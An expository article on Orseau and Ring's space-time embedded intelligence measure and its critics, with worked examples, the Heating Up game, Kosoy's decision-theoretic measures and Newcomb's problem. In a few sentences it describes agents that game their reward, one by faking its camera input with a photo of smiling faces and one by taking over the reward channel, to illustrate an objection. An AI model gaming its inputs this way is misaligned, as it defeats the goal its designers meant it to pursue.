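Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, which uses the measure to discuss copied and uploaded minds, writes the value without the recursion, as an ordinary expectation. For an initial program π₁, it is the average, over all sequences of states that can follow, of

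γ₂ · u(π₁ π₂) + γ₃ · u(π₁ π₂ π₃) + γ₄ · u(π₁ π₂ π₃ π₄) + …

with each sequence weighted by its probability under ρ. In Orseau and Ring's indexing, the first utility that counts is the one at step 2, after the world has acted on the initial program once. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, begin the sum at step 1, so the initial state earns utility too. This can affect a comparison only if the initial programs themselves differ in utility.

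### The length limit and the final definition

One problem remains. Before the first step, when nothing is known about the environment, the best initial program may be infinitely long, since a longer program can always contain more knowledge and more prepared responses. Orseau and Ring therefore bring back the limit L, but only for the initial program. Their final definition is

π* = the π₁ of at most L bits with the highest V(π₁)

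with V as in the last recursion. They interpret L as the number of bits that programmers are ready to use for the initial program. Fallenstein and Soares describe the permitted programs as those that can run on the machine where the agent starts. With a finite L there are finitely many candidates, so one of them must have the highest value. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the limit is unnecessary if the environment is finite, because the environment then has only so much room for a program.

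The L-bit limit applies only at the first step. If the world lets a program copy itself onto a thousand other computers, π₂ and later programs may be far longer than L bits. A designer with little memory may therefore do best with a program that grows, provided that growth is likely under ρ.

In the Legg-Hutter formula, the policy selects an action at every step. In the space-time embedded measure, everything after π₁ follows from the environment's computation on the agent's bits, so Orseau and Ring say that only the process that sets π₁, such as a team of programmers, exercises genuine choice. Because the programmers are also part of the environment, the agent is ultimately a product of the environment's initial conditions. Orseau and Ring raise the question of which environments are most likely to have produced a given set of bits, but they do not try to answer it.

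"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" claims that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. This fairly describes the programmers' situation, since they choose some initial code and then depend on the world for the rest. But the equation represents their goal only once somebody has written that goal as u, and the derivation doesn't help with that.

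### The world model, the utility function and the weights

The world model ρ gives the probability of each next state, given all the states so far. It can describe a single environment or a mixture of many. Orseau and Ring prefer to treat ρ as a universal prior biased by everything people know, or think relevant, about the actual world, because nobody is certain what the true environment is. They also allow ρ to be an accurate model of the real world, though they call this arguably unrealistic. They concede that they greatly lack insight into ρ, and much of the later criticism concerns this gap.

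The utility function u scores a whole sequence of states, so it can distinguish a robot that has worked without interruption from one that broke down and was repaired, even if the two are now identical. Leuenberger lets utility depend on the current state alone, which is simpler but loses such distinctions. The horizon weights γ determine how much each time step counts toward the score. A designer who puts most of the weight on the first hundred steps will prefer different programs from one who spreads it over a million.

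Orseau and Ring point out that the optimal program need not represent u or γ in any way. These functions are part of the definition of V, so they help determine which program is best, but the program itself is only a string of bits. Nor does the program need to represent ρ, which is also part of the definition. Similarly, someone who scores mousetraps by the number of mice they catch needs a model of mice and a way to count them, but the best trap may contain neither. A program might score well because it has an accurate world model and plans with it, but having a model and planning do not in themselves raise its score.

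An embedded agent changes its environment by computing anything at all, so if it calculates the consequences of its actions, it has to include the consequences of that calculation. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent should handle this self-reference. They define a value for each initial program, given the computation that the environment provides, and pick the program with the highest value. That program handles self-reference to whatever extent is best in its environment, possibly not at all. The definition therefore avoids the problem, but anyone designing a program that reasons about itself still has to solve it.

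### A tape and a pattern of cells

Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture such an agent. In one, the environment is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on several tapes, one of them reserved for the agent. The environment uses this tape like any other part of its working memory, with no oracle or special interface connecting it to the rest. The reading and writing heads on different tapes need not move in step. A world with several agents can have several such tapes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the agent in the most extreme version of the model as only a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape.

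The agent's tape is only part of the environment's internal state, so ρ needs the whole sequence of past states. If the agent's tape reads 0110 now, what it reads next may depend on the contents of the other tapes. The earlier states of the agent's tape provide evidence about those contents.

The other picture uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one simple rule. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) cites Life as an environment that can simulate any algorithm, and hence any computable agent, although each cell's next value depends only on the cell itself and its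 eight neighbours.

In Orseau and Ring's example, the initial program is a square patch of L cells in the Game of Life. A programmer chooses the initial state of every cell in the patch, while the surrounding cells, of which there may be infinitely many, may start in any state. Some critical part of the patch forms a particular pattern, which Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. The utility is 1 while this pattern survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the patch and destroy the heart. The Game of Life is deterministic, so the probabilities in ρ come entirely from uncertainty about the surrounding cells.

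The best initial patch keeps its heart safe from whatever is likely to arrive. Influences in Life spread by at most one cell per step, and a glider needs four steps to move one cell diagonally, so a large enough patch could detect a glider at its edge and react before it reached the centre. Orseau and Ring suggest that, if L is large enough, the agent may need to learn about its environment and respond in sophisticated and intelligent ways. Whether it needs to depends on ρ. A seven-cell Life pattern called the eater absorbs a glider that arrives on the right path, then restores itself. If gliders came only along a few known paths, a patch that shielded its heart with a few eaters might get a nearly perfect score without learning anything.

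Nothing keeps the agent inside its original square. The heart may drift across the grid, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may quickly blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring therefore say the later states πₜ can be understood as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function needs as input. The window can cover the entire environment, while π₁ stays within L bits. The utility could then be, for example, the number of live cells on the whole grid, scaled to between 0 and 1.

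### An illustration with two bits

The following example, which does not come from Orseau and Ring's paper, illustrates the measure in a world far smaller than Life. The agent consists of two bits, a heart and a shield. At each step, a hit comes with probability 1/2. If the agent has a shield, the hit uses it up; otherwise the hit destroys the heart. Neither bit comes back. The utility is 1 while the heart lasts and 0 afterwards. The weights are 1/2 for step 2, 1/4 for step 3, 1/8 for step 4 and so on.

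Each weight is half the one before. The value that remains after one step is therefore half of what the agent's new state would score as an initial program. For any state s, the recursion becomes

V(s) = Σ ρ(s′ | s) · [½ · u(s′) + ½ · V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Without a heart, the utility is 0 for ever, so V(no heart) = 0.

An agent with only a heart keeps it with probability 1/2 and loses it with probability 1/2:

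V(heart) = ½ · [½ · 1 + ½ · V(heart)] + ½ · 0 = ¼ + ¼ · V(heart)

The solution is V(heart) = 1/3.

An agent with both bits keeps its heart for at least one step whatever happens. It keeps the shield with probability 1/2 and otherwise becomes an agent with only a heart:

V(both) = ½ · [½ · 1 + ½ · V(both)] + ½ · [½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓] = 7/12 + ¼ · V(both)

The solution is V(both) = 7/9. If programmers may set both bits, the optimal initial program is therefore a heart with a shield.

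This calculation uses only states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a utility for each state. It involves no actions, observations or rewards. The measure ranks the possible agents even though the two bits are too few to hold a world model, a utility function or a set of weights.

Leuenberger's non-recursive form of the value gives the same results. A heart without a shield survives n steps only if no hit comes, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. A shielded heart survives if at most one hit comes, which has probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ.

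| Step | Weight | Chance that an unshielded heart still lasts | Chance that a shielded heart still lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the products gives 0.332 and 0.770 for these four steps, already close to the full scores of 1/3 and 7/9.

Behaviour affects the score only through the transition probabilities. If the second bit made the agent dodge, lowering the probability of a hit from 1/2 to 1/5 but leaving the heart without a shield, then V = ⅘ · [½ + ½ · V]. The dodging agent would score 2/3, less than the shielded agent's 7/9, although its heart would survive for 4 steps on average and the shielded heart for only 3. Orseau and Ring say that the best program in their cellular automaton maximises the expected number of steps for which the heart survives.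 That is not generally true, because weights that add up to 1 over an endless future cannot be equal for every step. In this example the early steps have the most weight, and the shield guarantees that the heart survives the first.

If a length limit lets programmers set only one bit and the other starts at 0, their best choice is a heart without a shield, which scores 1/3. In a modified world where a heart without a shield grows one whenever a step passes without a hit, the same one-bit program scores 5/11, because it can become a two-bit agent after the first step.

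Uncertainty about the world enters through ρ. Suppose the original world, where hits come half the time, and a peaceful world without any hits are equally likely. An unshielded heart scores 1/3 in the original world and 1 in the peaceful one, so its overall score is 2/3, compared with 8/9 for a shielded heart. In the recursion, the probability that an unshielded heart is lost at the first step is 1/4. If it survives that step, the peaceful world becomes twice as likely as the original, and the probability of losing the heart at the next step falls to 1/6. The agent has learned nothing, since both of its bits are the same before each step. The difference comes entirely from its history, which changes the evaluator's probabilities for the two worlds.

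## How the 2012 measure differs from reinforcement learning, and the objections to it

Space-time embedded intelligence, like the two measures that Orseau and Ring combined, scores an agent with a single number by averaging over what may happen to it. The three measures differ in most other respects.

| | Legg-Hutter measure | Bounded optimality | Space-time embedded intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
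| What gets the score | A policy | A program for a given machine | An initial program of at most L bits |
| What computes the agent | Nothing in the model | A fixed machine outside the environment | The environment |
| Can the agent die? | No | No | Yes |
| Where value comes from | Rewards that the environment sends | A utility function over the environment's states | A utility function over the agent's states, or over as much of the world as the evaluator likes |
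| What limits computation | Nothing | The machine's speed and memory | Whatever the environment provides |
| What the evaluator must supply | A reference machine | The machine, the environments and their probabilities, and a utility function | The world model ρ, the utility function u, the horizon weights γ and the limit L |

### Computation that heats the agent

Most of these differences follow from what computes the agent. In the Legg-Hutter measure, the environment receives only actions, so the computation used to choose an action has no effect on the world. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the Heating Up game, in which this computation does have an effect. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take a single prize, or it can break the box open and take all ten. To break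 the box open, it has to reverse a hash, a scrambling function that is very hard to undo, and this takes a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

Two machines can therefore output the same action and get different results. A machine that stores the answer to the hash in a table stays cool and wins ten prizes, while one that searches for the answer may overheat and win nothing. They have the same policy, so the Legg-Hutter measure must give them the same score. Soares concludes that no combination of a Legg-Hutter environment and an agent represents the game.

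A reader commenting on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), Soares's LessWrong post about the report, asked why the heat could not be one of the agent's observations, since a computer can have sensors that detect it. But in this model the environment has to produce the sensor reading, and it receives nothing from the agent except its actions. An engineer could write an environment with the right temperatures for one particular program, but the measure scores all agents on the same environments, and those temperatures would be wrong for most of them.

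Bounded optimality captures part of the game, because a program that searches too long misses its chance to act. But it cannot represent the overheating, because it treats the machine that runs the program as outside the room with the box.

In this game, the 2012 measure compares initial programs. Suppose the utility is a tenth of the number of prizes won, and only one late step has any weight. A program that takes a single prize scores 0.1. One that searches at full speed and overheats scores 0. A third program searches slowly and pauses to cool down, and its score is the probability, under ρ, that it opens the box before the game ends. If that probability is above 0.1, the slow program is the best of the three.

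### Scoring the world instead of the reward signal

A reinforcement-learning agent receives reward as an input, and Soares argues that few goals are really about inputs. In his example, which works like the delusion box, an agent rewarded when its video stream shows smiling faces would keep a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera. He concludes that a high Legg-Hutter score indicates great skill at taking over the reward channel, which is not what people mean by achieving a goal.

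He also cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test without containing the oscillator the researchers had in mind, and it depended on surroundings they had not considered part of the problem.

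The utility function in the 2012 measure can avoid the photograph problem because its input can cover the whole environment after the first step, so an evaluator can score the people rather than the video. But if the utility function depends only on the agent's own memory, a program can get the highest score by filling that memory with images of smiling people.

Scoring the world raises a difficulty that Soares calls ontology identification. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, and the score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The evaluator has to find the carbon atoms in the world model. If the model is a program whose state is a long string of bits, nothing marks which bits represent atoms. If the true physics is quantum mechanics, the things people call atoms correspond only roughly to the model's contents. The 2012 measure makes this harder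 when ρ is a mixture of many possible worlds, because the same function u has to measure diamond in all of them. A reward signal avoids this problem but is easy to fake.

### An environment that singles out one program

When the environment contains the agents' code, no reward-seeking agent is guaranteed to do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. This is because, as Orseau and Ring observe, for each agent π some environment rewards every agent except π.

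In this argument, each agent has its own bad environment, and no single environment defeats them all. Acting at random does not help an agent π, because the environment that punishes π responds to what the agent is and does not need to predict its actions. Random choices do protect agents from prediction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains why using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random wins half the time, even against a much more powerful opponent.

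Taken literally, the conclusion holds for dualistic agents too. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is 0, and a reward of 0 forever if it is 1, while a second environment does the reverse. Whatever an agent does first, some other agent beats it in at least one of these environments. Theorists usually deal with such traps by comparing an agent only with the best that any agent could still achieve from its current position.

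This weaker standard gives odd results when the environment can read code. If the environment checks only the initial program, no later action can help π, so π meets the standard while getting no reward. If the environment checks the code again at every step, π could escape by adding a superfluous line to itself, and an agent that meets the standard would have to discover this. Embedding therefore mainly changes why the guarantee fails. Embedded agents that behave identically can receive different average rewards, which is impossible in a dualistic model.

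The argument has little force against the 2012 measure, which uses an average. Under a universal prior, an environment that singles out π must contain a description of π, so its weight is 2^(−K(π)) up to a constant factor. If the shortest description of π is 1,000 bits long, this environment lowers π's score by roughly one part in 10^301. But the loss can be large if the evaluator chooses ρ badly. Hibbard's construction for the Legg-Hutter measure, which gives half the total weight to an arbitrary environment, would also work here.

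The argument is also about rewards. With a utility function u over states, the corresponding environment might erase π as soon as π appears, but this matters only if u assigns a low value to what is left.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

AIXI chooses an action at every step, whereas in the 2012 measure only the initial program can be chosen. Orseau and Ring say their framework makes it possible to discuss who the agent is, where it ends, what it means for it to live and die, and how it came to exist.

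Orseau and Ring's example of a heart pattern in the Game of Life leaves open what counts as the agent. If the agent is its initial program, it normally lasts for one step, because the cells then change. If it is whatever the utility function depends on, it consists of the heart alone, and the cells that protect the heart are its tools. By the same reasoning, if the utility is the number of live cells on the entire grid, the agent is the whole world. A figure in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* is captioned "Space-time embedded intelligence is one with everything." Orseau and Ring do not choose between these possibilities, and they do not have to, because the formula uses only ρ, u and γ.

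The formula has no separate term for death, so whether death lowers the score depends on the utility function u. If u is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, the program gains no more utility once the heart is lost. If u counts the repairs made to a bridge, a program that builds a good repair robot and is then erased may score higher than one that survives and repairs the bridge slowly.

Orseau and Ring point out that the usual framework assumes an agent at the first step, while theirs allows one to ask which worlds would have produced it. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) similarly criticizes the Legg-Hutter measure on the grounds that intelligent agents do not appear ready-made in a purely conceptual space. It also objects to assuming that the agent is clearly distinct from its environment and has a clearly defined goal. The 2012 measure drops the clear boundary after the first step,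 but somebody still has to designate L bits as the agent at that step. The measure also still assumes a goal, because u is part of its definition.

Marking out those bits is more important than it seems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the subject written at MIRI, explains why with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it can examine its own code, it may already know that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then 0, so calculating what it would get by taking the $5 requires dividing 0 by 0.

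An agent that relies on logical proofs can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 brings more. It might prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. It then takes the $5, which makes that statement true, because logic counts any "if … then" statement with a false first part as true. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that follow from their own provability, implies that such an agent always finds this proof and takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

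The problem is trivial for someone outside the world, who can put in an agent that takes the $5, then one that takes the $10, and compare the results. But Demski and Garrabrant note that anyone who can swap agents this way has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". The 2012 measure has such a hole, L bits in size, and the evaluator tries different programs in it. The evaluator can therefore say which program is best without working out what a given program could have done instead, but this does not help a program inside the world make a decision.

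Orseau and Ring concede a related drawback. Their 2012 measure folds the loop of action and observation into the sequence of states, which makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. They accept that for narrow AI this may be a step back from bounded optimality. A designer of chess programs, for example, wants to compare moves under a time limit, but the measure treats a move as just some bits in memory that happen to affect a screen. They think the drawback is acceptable for general AI, where the possibility that the world will alter or destroy the agent matters more. A designer could still use bounded optimality for a chess program and the embedded measure for a robot.

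### Too few assumptions

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed the measure in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013). She credits Orseau and Ring with solving two problems of the Legg-Hutter measure, which puts no limit on the agent's computing resources and lets nothing in the environment break the agent. But she finds their framework too general unless something constrains ρ. Wyeth and Hutter reached a similar verdict in 2025. To them, the measure seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

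For any program and any utility function that can reach its maximum, an evaluator can choose a ρ in which the world rewards that program with maximum utility and gives less to all others. The formula therefore can't rank agents until ρ is specified. That alone does not defeat the measure, since bounded optimality also leaves the environments and their probabilities to the designer. But Russell and Subramanian offered bounded optimality as a way to state a design problem, whereas Orseau and Ring present their measure as a definition of intelligence, so it is open to the objection that it leaves ρ unspecified. The Legg-Hutter measure leaves less unspecified, only the reference machine. Its critics have shown that the choice of machine can also put nearly any agent on top, though the machine has to be contrived.

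Orseau and Ring prefer to fill in the measure's unspecified prior with a universal prior biased by human knowledge, but sensible results would then depend almost entirely on the bias. An unbiased universal prior over sequences of states includes every computable sequence, and in most of them nothing runs the initial program. Suppose the utility is the proportion of ones in the agent's memory. The simplest way to continue a long run of ones is with more ones, so a memory filled with ones probably gets close to the maximum score and counts as the most intelligent program, even though it computes nothing.

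Soares argues that it would be strange to score an algorithm against all computable environments, because almost none of them contain it. One could keep only those that do, but researchers have found it hard to define what it means for a computation to contain an algorithm. *The World Is Bigger!* partly achieves this restriction by requiring the environment to be a universal computer that also simulates the agent. The environment then serves as the reference machine for measuring complexity, so nobody has to pick one separately. This requirement excludes worlds too simple to run an agent, but it does not determine how probable the remaining worlds are.

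Leuenberger does specify ρ, in applying the measure to human minds. He starts with the unbiased universal prior over sequences of mind-states (encoded states of a brain). The only evidence he adds is the present mind-state a, reasoning that it already contains everything the person knows. The person does not know where a falls in the sequence, so each position n gets a prior probability, with simpler numbers more probable. The expected utility of being in state a is then a weighted sum of the utilities of all mind-states b, where the weight of b is roughly 2^(−K(b|a)). K(b|a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a into b, so a state that takes ten more bits to derive than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

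To the extent that this works, it does so because a brain contains many traces of the world. Leuenberger argues that describing a randomly assembled human-like mind-state would take petabytes or so, while one that really existed can be described far more briefly by giving the laws of physics and directions for finding that brain in the universe they generate. The present state therefore points to the physical universe. A programmer's candidate for π₁ may contain no such traces, and the block of ones certainly doesn't, so the method does little for the comparison Orseau and Ring had in mind. It also changes what the measure covers, because the sum includes positions before the present one, and Leuenberger warns that the states need not appear in chronological order.

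*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that the framework's lack of assumptions is both its strength and its main defect. The framework can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent can change. But it has no separate observations, so unlike AIXI's equations, it includes no procedure for working out ρ from them. The book therefore returns to agents with actions and observations. This criticism is slightly too strong, because an evaluator can use the past states in the formula as evidence to revise the probabilities of different worlds. But that evidence arrives only after the initial program has been chosen and is running.

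The 2012 measure rests on few assumptions, which also limits what can be proved about it. Work on AIXI has produced results about when predictions converge and when an agent's performance approaches the best possible, but *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* proves nothing of this kind about its optimal program. The lack of such results seems to be the more serious part of Wyeth and Hutter's doubt, because a suitable ρ would determine how programs rank but would not by itself explain why the best ones are good.

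### The unknown world model

Orseau and Ring concede that they know little about ρ. One relevant fact they give is that our universe lets intelligent agents persist as patterns through long stretches of space and time, partly because skulls protect them. They hope the framework will help show what else one would need to know.

Soares objects that the 2012 measure explains little about naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, which is the part he most wants to understand. In his view, the measure describes the problem that humans face when they build an embedded agent, but it needs a ρ that already expresses what those humans believe.

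Soares contrasts this with the problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. A predictor outside the world sees one bit at a time and gives a probability for the next. Its score in each computable environment depends on how much probability it gave to the bits that actually came, and simpler environments count for more. This specifies which environments are possible, how to score a predictor in each, and how much each one counts. Soares says that all three questions are open for a predictor inside the world. The possible environments must include the real one, but present-day physics may be wrong, as Newton's was. It is unclear whether an agent should get credit for building a new sensor, or for changing the world so that it becomes easier to predict. Nobody knows how to define simplicity for a collection of "possible realities".

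In the 2012 measure, ρ determines which worlds are possible and how much weight each one gets, and u determines what earns credit. The evaluator supplies both, so Soares's questions can't be answered from the formula. Orseau and Ring did not set out to answer them, since a program can score well without having any beliefs. The objection is best read as describing a limit on what one can learn from the measure.

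Solomonoff's solution cannot be applied unchanged to an agent inside the world, because it relies on a predictor larger than every environment it considers. Soares illustrates this with a predictor that considers only environments that take at most t steps of computation per turn. Simulating them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor also takes more than t. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to every world in which it could exist.

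Demski and Garrabrant raise the same objection to the 2012 measure. They say it defines intelligence by way of a sort of super-intelligent designer, who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it can define rationality only by means of an agent much bigger than its environment, and the designer is also bigger than the world. They do not object to the designer's calculation being impractical. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an abstract model that nobody would ever run, because it helps explain things that people do run.

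One can fairly answer that every measure takes an outside view, and that "the designer" only stands for an instruction to pick the highest score. But AIXI's equations also describe a way of thinking, which is to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations, favour the simple ones, and plan accordingly. That is a large part of why people study them. The 2012 measure defines an optimum without describing how an agent should think, so the theory of belief for agents inside the world that Demski and Garrabrant want would have to come from elsewhere.

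Kosoy raises a further problem, which she calls verifiability, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. She argues that because natural selection produced human intelligence with limited computing resources, it should be possible to measure intelligence with limited resources. A Solomonoff-style mixture puts no limit on how long its environments take to compute, so any score based on it would require far too much computation. She is criticizing the Legg-Hutter measure, but the same problem applies to the 2012 measure if ρ is a mixture of that kind. Her premise is disputable because selection tested organisms only in the world they lived in, without simulating others. With its limited resources, it may have measured success on Earth rather than general intelligence.

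### Trivial goals

The score also depends on the utility function, and some utility functions are easy to maximize. If u is always 1, every program gets the maximum, including an empty one. If u is 1 as long as a certain bit stays 0, and nothing in the world is likely to change that bit, a program that does nothing is close to optimal. Kosoy calls this the degeneracy problem in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. For some utility functions, very simple agents are optimal without doing anything people associate with intelligence, such as modelling the outside world. She suggests that it might make sense to ask whether an agent is intelligent without first choosing a utility function. Her own proposal replaces ρ with something more constrained, but she says this does not solve the problem.

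An obvious remedy is to average over many utility functions, as the Legg-Hutter measure averages over environments. In its simplest form this fails completely. For every utility function u there is an opposite one, 1 − u, which is high where u is low. The horizon weights add up to 1, so for any program

V(π₁ scored by u) + V(π₁ scored by 1 − u) = 1

If the average gives u and its opposite equal weight, every program scores 1/2. In the earlier world with a heart and a shield, the shielded heart scores 7/9 when the goal is to keep the heart and 2/9 when the goal is to lose it. The bare heart scores 1/3 and 2/3. Hibbard found that weighting environments equally makes all agents equally intelligent under the Legg-Hutter measure, and weighting opposite goals equally has the same effect here.

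The Legg-Hutter measure avoids this problem because the agent can learn from its rewards which of two opposite goals it has and act differently in each case. In the 2012 measure, u is part of the evaluator's formula, and the program need not receive it. One could instead score a device that first receives a description of the goal. A device that sets both bits when told to keep the heart, and neither when told to lose it, would score 7/9 on the first goal and 1 on the second, an average of 8/9. This is closer to the informal idea of an ability to achieve many different goals, but it brings back an input channel, and somebody would still have to decide which goals to include and how to weight them.

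Orseau and Ring could also accept the result. Their definition selects the best program for a given purpose in a given world, and if the purpose needs no intelligence, the program it selects has none. This is a sensible way to choose a program for a robot, but it is an incomplete measure of intelligence, because a high score may come from a capable program, an easy goal or an easy world, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

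## Scoring the decision to create an agent, 2013 and 2014

Vanessa Kosoy thought the 2012 framework was too general without a constraint on the world model ρ. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, she therefore considers only worlds that have behaved for some time as the agent's maker expects. She then treats the agent's program as a decision by its maker, so which program counts as the most intelligent depends on which decision theory one accepts.

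### Five problems with the Legg-Hutter measure

Kosoy begins with a list of what is wrong with the Legg-Hutter measure.

| Problem | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The agent may use unlimited computing resources, and need not even be computable |
| Duality | Nothing that happens in the environment can change or break the agent |
| Ontology | Value depends on actions and observations, not on the state of the world, so agents do well by faking their inputs |
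| Degeneracy | Once any utility function is allowed, very simple agents are optimal for some of them |
| Verifiability | Working out a score takes vastly more computation than nature had available when it produced intelligence |

She credits Orseau and Ring with solving the efficiency and duality problems. Efficiency requires only a fixed machine and a limit on the program's length. Duality is harder because the agent has to become part of the world's state, and they use the unconstrained ρ for this.

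Kosoy added degeneracy and verifiability to the list. She notes that even if the right measure can be computed efficiently, finding a program with a human-level score may be infeasible. Evolution would then have succeeded by luck, and we would observe that success only because it produced us. Engineers might have to copy the human brain to build anything comparable.

### A world that follows a model for t steps

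Kosoy describes a universe as a sequence of states, each encoded as a natural number. A state could be the contents of a computer's memory together with its latest input, or the cells of a cellular automaton. The agent's maker has a tentative model, D, of this universe. Anyone who programs a robot, for example, needs some idea of how its processor works.

The quasi-Solomonoff distribution is roughly the universal prior, or Solomonoff distribution, updated on the universe having behaved as D describes for t steps. The number t represents the amount of evidence for D. The agent's program is part of the state at step t, after which the universe may depart from D.

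Suppose there are three hypotheses about the universe. The first is 5 bits long and contradicts D at the first step. The second is 20 bits long and always agrees with D. The third is 30 bits long and agrees with D until step t, then departs from it. Under the universal prior, the first has 32,768 times the weight of the second. After t steps that match D, the first is ruled out, and the second has 1,024 times the weight of the third. The universe will therefore probably keep following D, but the agent's maker has not ruled out a departure from it.

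Kosoy allows three kinds of model. One kind, the constraint model, only separates possible changes of state from impossible ones. For example, it might require a computer's memory to follow the machine's rules but let its input change in any way. The distribution is then the universal prior conditioned on nothing impossible happening in the first t steps.

A complete model gives a probability for every change of state. The universe follows these probabilities until step t, and the universal prior governs what happens afterwards. The maker can include as much of the world in the model as she likes, and the utility function can depend on anything in it. Kosoy intends this to solve the ontology problem.

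A dynamics model D consists of laws that stay the same over time, without initial conditions. Kosoy imagines drawing one universe from the universal prior, then starting another from the same initial states and letting it follow D. She keeps only the cases in which the two universes agree up to step t.

Constraining the world in this way removes one of the odd results of using an unbiased universal prior in the 2012 measure, which is that a memory full of ones scores highly. If D contains the rules of a processor, most of the weight goes to universes where the processor has worked for t steps and will probably keep working. The score of a block of ones then depends on what the processor does with it.

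Kosoy also claimed, in reply to a reader, that the choice of reference machine matters less as D becomes more complex. She recommended putting as much knowledge as possible into D and keeping the reference machine as simple as possible. This is good practical advice, but it does not address the worst cases that Hibbard and others constructed. A contrived reference machine can give a short code to a universe that follows D for t steps and then rewards one particular program. Evidence for D from those t steps does not count against such a universe. Kosoy returned to this problem in 2014.

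### The program as its maker's decision

Given the distribution, it seems natural to score a program Q by the utility one should expect if the agent turns out to be Q, but that "if" can be interpreted in several ways. Kosoy compares the choice of Q to a decision, such as a programmer's decision about what code to put into her robot. The natural selection of human DNA is a "decision" in the same loose sense. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to evaluate decisions, and each of their theories yields a different measure.

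Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the world probably is, given the news that the agent has performed it. The corresponding measure is an ordinary conditional expectation:

I_EDT(Q) = E[U | the program at step t is Q]

Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the act causally, and not merely as evidence. Kosoy expresses this with a "divine intervention" that puts Q in place at step t, whatever the universe's history would otherwise have produced:

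I_CDT(Q) = E[U | an intervention at step t makes the program Q]

A program can score highly on the evidential measure because it tends to appear in good universes, even if it does nothing to make them good. Suppose half of all universes are pleasant, with a utility of 0.9, and half are unpleasant, with a utility of 0.1, whatever the program does. Program Q appears in 9% of the pleasant universes and 1% of the unpleasant ones. Learning that the program is Q raises the probability of a pleasant universe to 90%, so Q scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A program with the opposite frequencies scores 0.18, although neither program affects utility. In Kosoy's version, pink unicorns are fond of a certain program and also produce a lot of utility, which makes the program look intelligent.

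The causal measure gives both programs 0.5, because the intervention gives no evidence about which universe we are in. But it gets this result by disconnecting the program from its own history. Kosoy objected in April 2013 that agents who score well on this measure cannot learn anything about the universe from their own nature. A person who notices an inborn fear of heights can infer something about the conditions in which her ancestors lived, but that inference would have no basis if an intervention had created her. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, compares the uncaused choices of causal decision theory to dualist theories of free will. The causal measure brings back some of the dualism that Kosoy wanted to remove from the measure of intelligence.

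### Newcomb's problem

These theories disagree most famously about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An agent can take either a large opaque box or both that box and a small one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

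Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and fills the boxes before step t, when the programmer installs the program. Let the utility be the number of dollars won. A robot whose program takes one box probably faces a full box, and a robot whose program takes both probably faces an empty one. The evidential scores are

I_EDT(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

I_EDT(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

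For the causal scores, let p be the probability that the large box is full. An intervention at step t cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so p is the same for both programs:

I_CDT(one box) = p × 1,000,000

I_CDT(two boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The two-box program scores 1,000 more than the one-box program for every p. Yet programmers who install it usually see their robots win $1,000, while those who install the one-box program usually see theirs win $1,000,000.

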